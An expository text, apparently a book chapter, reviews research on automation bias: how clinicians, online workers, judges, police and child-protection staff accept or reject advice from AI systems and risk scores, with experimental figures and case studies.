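Green's argument that people cannot reliably correct software's mistakes rests largely on experiments. Researchers have since run larger experiments and tested doctors on tasks close to their daily work. Reviewers accepted some wrong advice in nearly all of these studies, but the share they accepted ranged from under a tenth to more than half, depending on the kind of mistake, the reviewer and how hard the advice was to check.

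### The two errors and how to measure them

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice. In the invented hospital, a nurse makes one if she starts emergency treatment because of one of the 495 false alerts, although the patient is plainly well. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The software sends no alert for 20 patients who will deteriorate. If one of them is visibly getting worse and the nurse walks past because no alert has come, she makes an omission error. The error counts as automation bias only if she would have noticed the patient without the software.

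To measure deference, researchers usually give people wrong advice in some cases and compare their answers with judgements of the same cases made without advice. Suppose 70% of doctors find a fracture on an X-ray by themselves, but only 50% find it after software reports that the bone is intact. The wrong advice has lowered the detection rate by 20 percentage points. The 30% who would have missed the fracture anyway are not evidence of deference.

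Some experimenters ask people for an answer before showing them the system's advice, so they can count how often people drop a correct answer for the system's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) call this accepting a "negative consultation". Asking for an answer first may understate how often people defer to wrong advice in practice. People who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, whereas a hospital nurse usually sees the alert before she sees the patient.

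Agreement with correct advice does not show whether a reviewer is deferring to it. A nurse who checks each alert carefully and a nurse who confirms every alert unread will both accept the 80 correct alerts, and will differ only in how they respond to the 495 false ones. Similarly, if an agency's staff agree with a score 95% of the time, the system may be good and the staff careful, or the staff may have stopped checking.

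### From the cockpit to the mammogram

The early research concerned pilots. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid was usually right but sometimes failed to report an event or recommended the wrong action, while the other instruments were always accurate. When the aid failed to report an event, people who had it were more likely to miss the event than people who had only the instruments. They also followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted. The researchers' explanation, quoted in the medical article *Black Box Warning*, was that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

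Medical researchers later found similar effects. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong judgement by 26%.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a standard category for how suspicious it looked. They believed that an AI system was suggesting categories. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

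| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions. But the radiologists never read the images without suggestions, a limit the team acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Some would have misjudged some of those 12 mammograms anyway. A fall of 60 points is probably too large for difficult images alone to explain, but the share due to the advice remains unknown. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and wrong so often.

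### Acting on wrong advice

The largest recent experiment, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), involved routine data checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", and the worker marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the AI's supposed figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same material. They scored only the last seven screens, four of which contained a mistake.

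Workers caught 82% of the mistakes in which a digit was wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, both of which they could check against the table in front of them. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that broke a definition in the instructions, which they could find only by understanding the rules. Wrong risk scores are mostly like these harder mistakes, since a nurse has no table in which to look up whether a patient will deteriorate. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows how many wrong suggestions people accepted but not how many errors the suggestions caused.

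Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The experts' estimates improved overall with the AI, but they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI one at a rate of about 7%. Older studies in other medical fields had found rates between 6% and 11%.

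Because the answer was a number, the team could also study *anchoring*, the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight given to the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the pathologist ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

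Anchoring can be reasonable because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. If the adviser is as good as the expert, giving the advice a weight near 0.5 is sensible. Anchoring does harm when people give a badly wrong estimate the same weight as a good one. A reviewer who sees the risk score first also has no independent estimate to average it with.

Two recent studies tested doctors with language models, which give advice in fluent paragraphs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into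 three of the six recommendations.

Doctors with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the tool. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the drop in scores, though it may have reduced it.

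Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied the mistakes of CORA, a working assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

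In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). The result depended heavily on the citations.

| | Physician judged that a citation supported CORA's answer | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

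A careful reviewer should read the sources, and doing so usually helped. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians gave up the right one. The physicians rated the citations themselves, so those already persuaded by a wrong answer may have judged its sources more generously. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the bottom row covers only 23 and 25 decisions.

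### Missing what the system did not flag

Most experiments test commission errors, which are easier to stage. Better evidence on omission errors now comes from breast screening in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms unaided, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose cases in which the system made real errors, missing a cancer in 14 and marking something harmless in another 14.

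For the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. An unmarked image seems to have reassured them. The readers did better with AI on the images with false marks, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% unaided.

Both changes could have one cause, since readers who call fewer images suspicious will miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. All ten also read unaided first, so something other than the AI may have changed between the rounds. But the same pattern appears in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, where AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut their time per examination by 38%. *The message matters* cites several earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers when a computer aid failed to mark them than when they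 had no aid.

Eye-tracking showed that Taib's readers looked around slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This difference is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so the readers may often have looked at the cancer and decided it was not cancer.

If the hospital's nurses behaved like these readers, then of the 20 patients the software misses, they would notice about 14 without the software but only about 8 with it. The vendor's figure of 80% sensitivity does not include that loss. Bedside care differs from reading images, and a patient can call for help, so the real loss might be much smaller. Green's proposal would require the hospital to run a trial that would measure it.

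AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Taib's team recommended setting thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. The team also warned against adding marks, since reading took 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none. Minimising missed cancers without adding marks is hard with the same software. When the hospital lowered its threshold, it halved missed patients but doubled false alerts.

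### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also make a decision worse by rejecting correct advice, a tendency that researchers call *algorithm aversion*. In the skin disease study, physicians kept their wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were initially wrong and CORA was right. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 23 decisions, but CORA was usually right, so they had far fewer chances to make that mistake.

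People can also fail to benefit from good advice without openly rejecting it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. The two groups' diagnostic reasoning did not differ significantly, although GPT-4 alone did much better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a more recent trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion, but the doctors with AI were no better than the AI alone.

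People sometimes trust machines less than colleagues. In many countries two radiologists read each mammogram, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested AI as the first reader. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. Final accuracy was lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the software raised more false alarms at its chosen threshold.

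### When the pair does worse than the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared a person, an AI system and the two together. It expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

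People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, as review clauses require.

How well people and AI performed together depended mainly on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks.

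| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has made a mistake, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice almost indiscriminately. This supports Green's first objection, and it gives a hospital a reason to test whether its nurses outperform the software before relying on them to correct it.

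In a newer synthesis in *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI and extract their data. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

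Almost none of the studies in the 2026 analysis were also in the 2024 one, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is not specific to one set of experiments. The 2024 analysis is still more relevant to most risk scores, because the 2026 one excluded simple predictive models. Results varied enormously within both analyses, so neither average can predict what will happen in a particular hospital.

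### What makes people defer more or less

Making it harder to disagree with a system affects people's decisions, but not always for the worse. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers corrected fewer figures and accepted more mistakes, but they also changed fewer figures that had been right. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. An agency that demands a written reason only for overrides should therefore expect fewer overrides, both right and wrong. These two effects do not cancel out in a hospital, where wrongly dismissing an alert can lead to a death and wrongly accepting one leads to an unnecessary visit.

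Findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. The FDA assumes in its guidance that automation bias increases when a professional has to hurry. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by setting a time limit for half of the images. Under time pressure, their experts did not abandon correct judgements more often, but they relied more on the AI, and when they went wrong, their answers were further from the truth. Some of the earlier studies the team reviewed found more reliance under time pressure, and others found less. One possible reason is that a person in a hurry can save time by either accepting advice or ignoring it, depending on which is quicker. For example, a nurse with five minutes for each alert might start confirming them all, or might stop opening them.

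Experienced reviewers are usually less swayed by mistaken automated advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI wrongly flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers judged the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Rosbach's more experienced experts also relied less on the AI. However, a review of 45 studies, summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), found that less experienced clinicians may gain more from AI, though not consistently. The people most likely to be misled by AI may therefore also benefit most from it.

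Taib's readers were highly experienced, and they still missed cancers that the AI had not marked. Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against cases the software misses, because a false alarm directs them to something they can examine and reject. None of these experiments compared the two directly, but the possibility matters to a hospital that relies on senior nurses to catch what the software misses.

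Trust in AI also predicts deference. A week or more before the task, 1,230 of Beck's workers answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who disliked it caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall. However, the test favoured distrust because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. A worker who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything 43%. With a system that is right 98% of the time, the same distrust would do more harm than good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. The cadets switched from their own answer to follow incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. The difference might come from training or from the kind of person who applies to West Point.

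In Beck's experiment, half the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus by being in the most accurate tenth of that half, but the bonus made no difference. It may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best.

The evidence that explanations help is mixed, though vendors often present them as the remedy. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. *AI Consilium* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures and offers a possible reason. Only ten of the papers included conditions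 in which participants learned whether each answer was right. When people received explanations without this feedback, they did worse with AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they received both, they tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), though that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The comparison is between different studies, so feedback may not be the cause. It is a plausible cause, because people can't learn when to distrust a system without finding out when it was wrong. The hospital's nurses usually learn within a day or two whether a patient deteriorated, but a judge who sends someone to prison because of a high score never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

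### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Experimenters make the AI err more often than most real systems do, because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe a few errors. The hospital's software is a partial exception to this generalisation.

| Setting | Wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Dratsch's mammograms, after the first ten | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Beck's emissions figures, after the first three | 4 of 7 (57%) |
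| ChatGPT cases in Pakistan, flawed group | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Taib's mammograms | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Trial of AI for lung pathology | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) |
| Invented hospital, patients with an alert | 495 of 575 (86%) |
| Invented hospital, patients without an alert | 20 of 9,425 (0.2%) |

In the lung pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong predictions led pathologists into a mistake in 12 observations. That is 10% of the 120 wrong predictions, similar to the rates in other experiments, but only 0.2% of all observations, because the model was rarely wrong. A buyer needs the first figure to judge how easily wrong predictions mislead reviewers, and the second to judge the resulting harm.

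The hospital's alerts are wrong more often than the systems tested in the laboratory, and nurses will see so many false alerts that ignoring a correct one may become the greater danger. Among patients without an alert, errors are far rarer than in the laboratory. Taib's readers met a missed cancer in nearly a quarter of their cases, whereas the hospital's nurses would meet a missed patient about once in every 470 of these patients. People who rarely see a system fail may watch it less closely than any experiment can reproduce.

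The stakes in these experiments are also artificial. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several experiments with clear automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the task, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was usually weaker or absent when experts did something close to their own job. The mammography results are an important exception, although the cancers that readers missed in the tests did not leave any woman untreated. Professionals also behave differently when they know that a test contains many cases of disease. In the *Reader bias* study, radiologists found many more of the cancers than the original screening had, but also raised many more false alarms.

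Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers focus on whether clinicians agree with AI and neglect whether it is useful to them. A clinician may ignore a correct alert because she already knew the patient was ill, and an experiment would record this as a failure to use good advice.

Trials in working clinics avoid some of these problems but rarely measure deference directly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so wholesale copying is unlikely. The comparison could not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

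## What happens when courts, police and social services use risk scores

In laboratory experiments, people accept many of the errors that researchers plant in automated advice. Officials who use risk scores at work also have other evidence, rules about who may overrule whom, and careers that a bad decision can damage. American judges, the group that researchers have studied most closely, depart from risk scores far more often than the experiments suggest. Police officers in Spain rarely depart from them, and some American detectives have treated a computer's face match as conclusive.

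### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant must deposit money, known as cash or money bail, to leave jail before trial. By June 2011, judges in Kentucky were already receiving a score for the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. That month, the state began recommending that judges not require cash bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, though judges could still require it.

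Megan Stevenson, an economist who works on criminal justice, published the first study of the change in 2018. According to a summary of the Kentucky findings from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge released 37% of them without money bail, overruling the recommendation about two times in three. Stevenson also found that the effect faded as judges went back to their earlier habits.

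The recommendations still affected bail decisions. They were introduced in June 2011, while the scores stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares cases just below the cutoff for a lenient recommendation with cases just above it, before and after that change. Near the cutoff, the lenient recommendation raised the number of decisions without money bail by about 50%. Across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases, the increase was 10 to 15 percentage points.

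Albright's figure is larger than the four-point rise partly because it counts lenient bail decisions rather than releases. A defendant who would have paid bail and gone home now goes home without paying, which raises the first count but not the second. Judges had known defendants' risk all along, so the score alone cannot explain the change.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. Nonviolent offenders with low scores were recommended for a punishment other than prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared otherwise similar offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences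 were about 23% shorter.

The scores influenced judges, but judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion. They also gave harsher sentences to people with high scores, and overall imprisonment for nonviolent offences did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over the years. The published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment.

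Age accounted for much of the difference between judges' decisions and the tool's recommendations. Young people reoffend more often, so they received high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by four percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may accept the prediction and still think prison is wrong, so an override is not always a failure to use good advice.

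When judges in Virginia used their discretion, they were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, and racial disparities grew in the courts that seemed to rely on the tool most. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges with more Black defendants in their courts were less likely to follow lenient recommendations, so Black defendants gained less from them than white defendants with identical scores.

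### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

The Kentucky and Virginia studies had to infer the effect of a score from cutoffs and dates, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab could randomise its use. They tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal record to rate the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from one to six. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court.

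*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the court only if the last digit of the case number was even. The commissioner, the judicial officer at the first hearing, also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job and family, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the alleged crime.

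The trial covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with a two-year follow-up. Data from the first year showed little overall effect. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show a modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of five for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

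Other outcomes were similar with and without the PSA. People committed new crimes in 28% of cases with it and 27% without it, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues pool the whole trial period in their summary, so it does not show whether the shift in decisions would have faded as it did in Kentucky and Virginia.

They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well, because those with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have done little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would commit a new offence or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail. For the other 95%, the commissioner's choice made no difference to the outcome, so even a perfect score could not have helped.

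Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, see this as a general fault of risk scores. A risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, but a decision-maker also needs to know whether intervening would help. The invented hospital's software has the same fault, because it predicts which patients will deteriorate but not which of them treatment can save.

Their own data come from a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. A Utah judge makes the first bail decision without a hearing, from a file containing the charges, the arresting officer's statement of a paragraph or two, and whatever criminal history the judge looks up. Neither side's lawyers take part. Utah's judges turned out to be much harsher than the tool, whereas Dane County's commissioners were usually more lenient. The Dane County figures in the table come from interim data in Ben-Michael,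 Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| Decision compared with the PSA's recommendation | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Utah's judges had the PSA but still set cash bail in about 72% of the cases in which it recommended release without bail.

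### Why a high agreement rate does not show over-reliance

In Dane County and Utah, the rate at which officials agreed with the PSA mainly reflects how similar their decisions already were to its recommendations, rather than how much they deferred to it. Dane County's commissioners agreed with the PSA in 75.5% of cases, but commissioners who never saw the recommendation made the same choice 69.9% of the time, so showing it added only 5.6 points. In Utah the agreement rate was far lower, at 48.3%, but showing the PSA had about the same effect, at six points.

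Some agreement also comes from chance. Without the PSA, Dane County's commissioners gave signature bonds in about 75% of cases, and the tool recommended them in about 64%. If the two had chosen at those rates with no information in common, they would still have agreed in

0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 57%

of cases. The problem is worse when the score concerns something rare. The hospital's software sends alerts for 575 of its 10,000 patients. A nurse who never saw an alert and picked 500 patients at random would agree with the software about 90% of the time, because both would leave most patients alone.

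Agreement rates also don't show whether the official or the score was right. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not make commissioners' decisions more accurate. They also found that following it automatically would have been worse, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. A commissioner who agreed with it more often would therefore have made more mistakes.

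Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this literature and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, with no sign that judges rely on them too much. They point to Virginia, where the influence of the scores shrank over time, as evidence against the fear that officials gradually stop thinking for themselves. They also report that Dane County's commissioners followed the PSA 70% of the time when they had it, but the trial's table gives that figure for commissioners who did not have it.

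The conclusion is well supported for the tools the review covers, but nearly all the evidence is American and most of the tools are simple formulas. An earlier review of six common pretrial tools found predictive accuracy between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges might defer more to a system that was right more often, or that gave reasons in fluent paragraphs. An average can also hide a minority of officials who defer heavily, as the most responsive courts in Virginia suggest.

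A judge's independence does not guarantee good judgement either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm when they departed from it. Those judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial.

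### A faulty score at a child protection hotline

Agreement between staff and a score is more informative when the score is wrong. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a score from 1 to 20 for calls to its child protection hotline. It estimates how likely a child is to later be removed from home. Staff handling a call use the score, along with the caller's account and the family's records, to recommend whether the county should investigate. The county investigates calls with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception.

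For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff saw. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

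Suppose two calls both show a score of 15, but the second should have scored 8. Staff who relied only on the displayed score would treat them alike. If staff investigate calls like the first more often than calls like the second, they must be responding to something else, such as what the caller said or what the records showed.

This kind of accident has some advantages over an experiment. The staff were handling calls about real children and did not know they were being tested. The software had produced the errors itself. A researcher could not ethically have planted them, since a score that was too low might have led staff to ignore a child in danger. The researchers also found that staff had changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they were not catching errors simply by ignoring the tool.

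The result is still weaker than that of a randomised trial, because the fault affected families whose records contained the miscalculated information, and their calls may have differed from others in other ways. Even a correct score is only an estimate of risk, so a family with a correct score of 8 may need help more urgently than one with a score of 15. Staff also caught many of the errors but not all of them. The study is good evidence that people with their own sources of information can notice when a score does not fit, but it can't show how often the hotline made the right decision.

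### Spanish police and partner violence

Spain's Interior Ministry has run VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of repeated partner violence, since 2007. When a woman reports abuse, a police officer answers standard questions about her case, and the software assigns a risk level that determines her protection, from occasional phone calls to constant police guard. For most of the system's history there were five levels, from negligible to extreme. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low.

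Police in Spain use VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. Officials told The New York Times for a July 2024 investigation that officers accept the computed risk level about 95% of the time. The newspaper also reported that since 2007 current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low rating. One of them was Lobna Hemid, whose husband stabbed her to death in 2022, seven weeks after she had gone to the police and received a low rating.

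The ratings can still help the police decide whom to guard, even though 55 of the 98 women killed had one of the two lowest ratings. Most women in the system have one of those two ratings. If 85% do, the other 15% would account for 43 of the 98 killings, and a woman in the upper levels would be about four times as likely to be killed as one in the lower levels. But more than half of the killings would still happen among women in the lower levels, where an officer's own judgement is the main protection left.

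The 95% figure is open to the same doubts as Dane County's 75.5%. Nobody has published a comparison with officers who assessed the same women without the software. The figure could also understate how much officers contribute, because they supply the software's inputs. An officer who is worried about a woman can answer a doubtful question in a way that raises her risk level, and this would not count as an override. An officer in a hurry can also tick the boxes quickly and accept the result. The figure alone is therefore very weak evidence of the quality of the review.

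In 2025 the police introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which dropped the negligible level. Every woman with an active case now has at least a low rating and the follow-up that goes with it. This reduces the harm when a low rating is wrong and nobody notices, even if officers get no better at disagreeing with the software. The drawback is that officers must now check on many women who would previously have had the lowest priority, so a force with the same number of officers may have less time for those in the greatest danger.

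### Arrests after an unverified face match

American police forces that use facial recognition usually have a rule against treating a match as proof. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2019) is typical. The centre runs face searches for other police agencies, and must attach a warning to every result that it is provided "only as an investigative lead" and is not a positive identification. Under the policy, a match also does not by itself give police probable cause, the level of evidence required for an arrest. Clearview's contract contains a similar condition.

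A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 examined 23 police departments that kept detailed records of their use of facial recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. The newspaper counted at least eight people in the United States who were wrongfully arrested after a false match. The true number is probably higher, because defendants often never learn that police used the software, and some may have pleaded guilty to lesser charges.

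The Detroit case that Ben Green discusses was the first wrongful arrest based on a facial recognition match to become widely known. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The software had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photo. Detectives then showed that photo in a line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had watched only the same video, not the theft itself.

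In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, for indecent exposure. The victim had picked him out of a photo line-up after a facial recognition search. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and that his phone's location data put him miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

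In both cases the police had done something beyond the search, and could have believed that they had verified the match. But a photo line-up does not provide independent evidence when the suspect is in it because he resembles the culprit. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the leads from a face search are correct. A witness picks the culprit's photo 80% of the time when it is in the line-up. If the suspect is innocent, the witness picks him only 10% of the time when he looks like anyone else, but 50% of the time when he closely resembles the culprit. After the witness picks the suspect from the face search, the probability that he is guilty is

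(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%.

If police had found him through an equally reliable tip unrelated to his appearance, the same identification would raise the probability to 89%. A detective used to cases that start with such tips will overestimate the evidence when police found the suspect by his appearance.

The usual rule includes no warning against this. Indiana's policy requires "further investigation" but does not define it, so a line-up seems to qualify. Detroit's police went further in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, agreeing not to arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

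Indiana's arrangement also shows that the reviewer and the decision-maker can work for different organisations. The centre's trained analysts compare the faces and should have a colleague check their work. The detective who receives the result works for another agency, lacks the analysts' training and doesn't see the other candidates. The analysts cannot stop an arrest, so, as at Kenwood High School, the people who best understand the software's output have the least control over what happens next.

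### Why officials respond so differently

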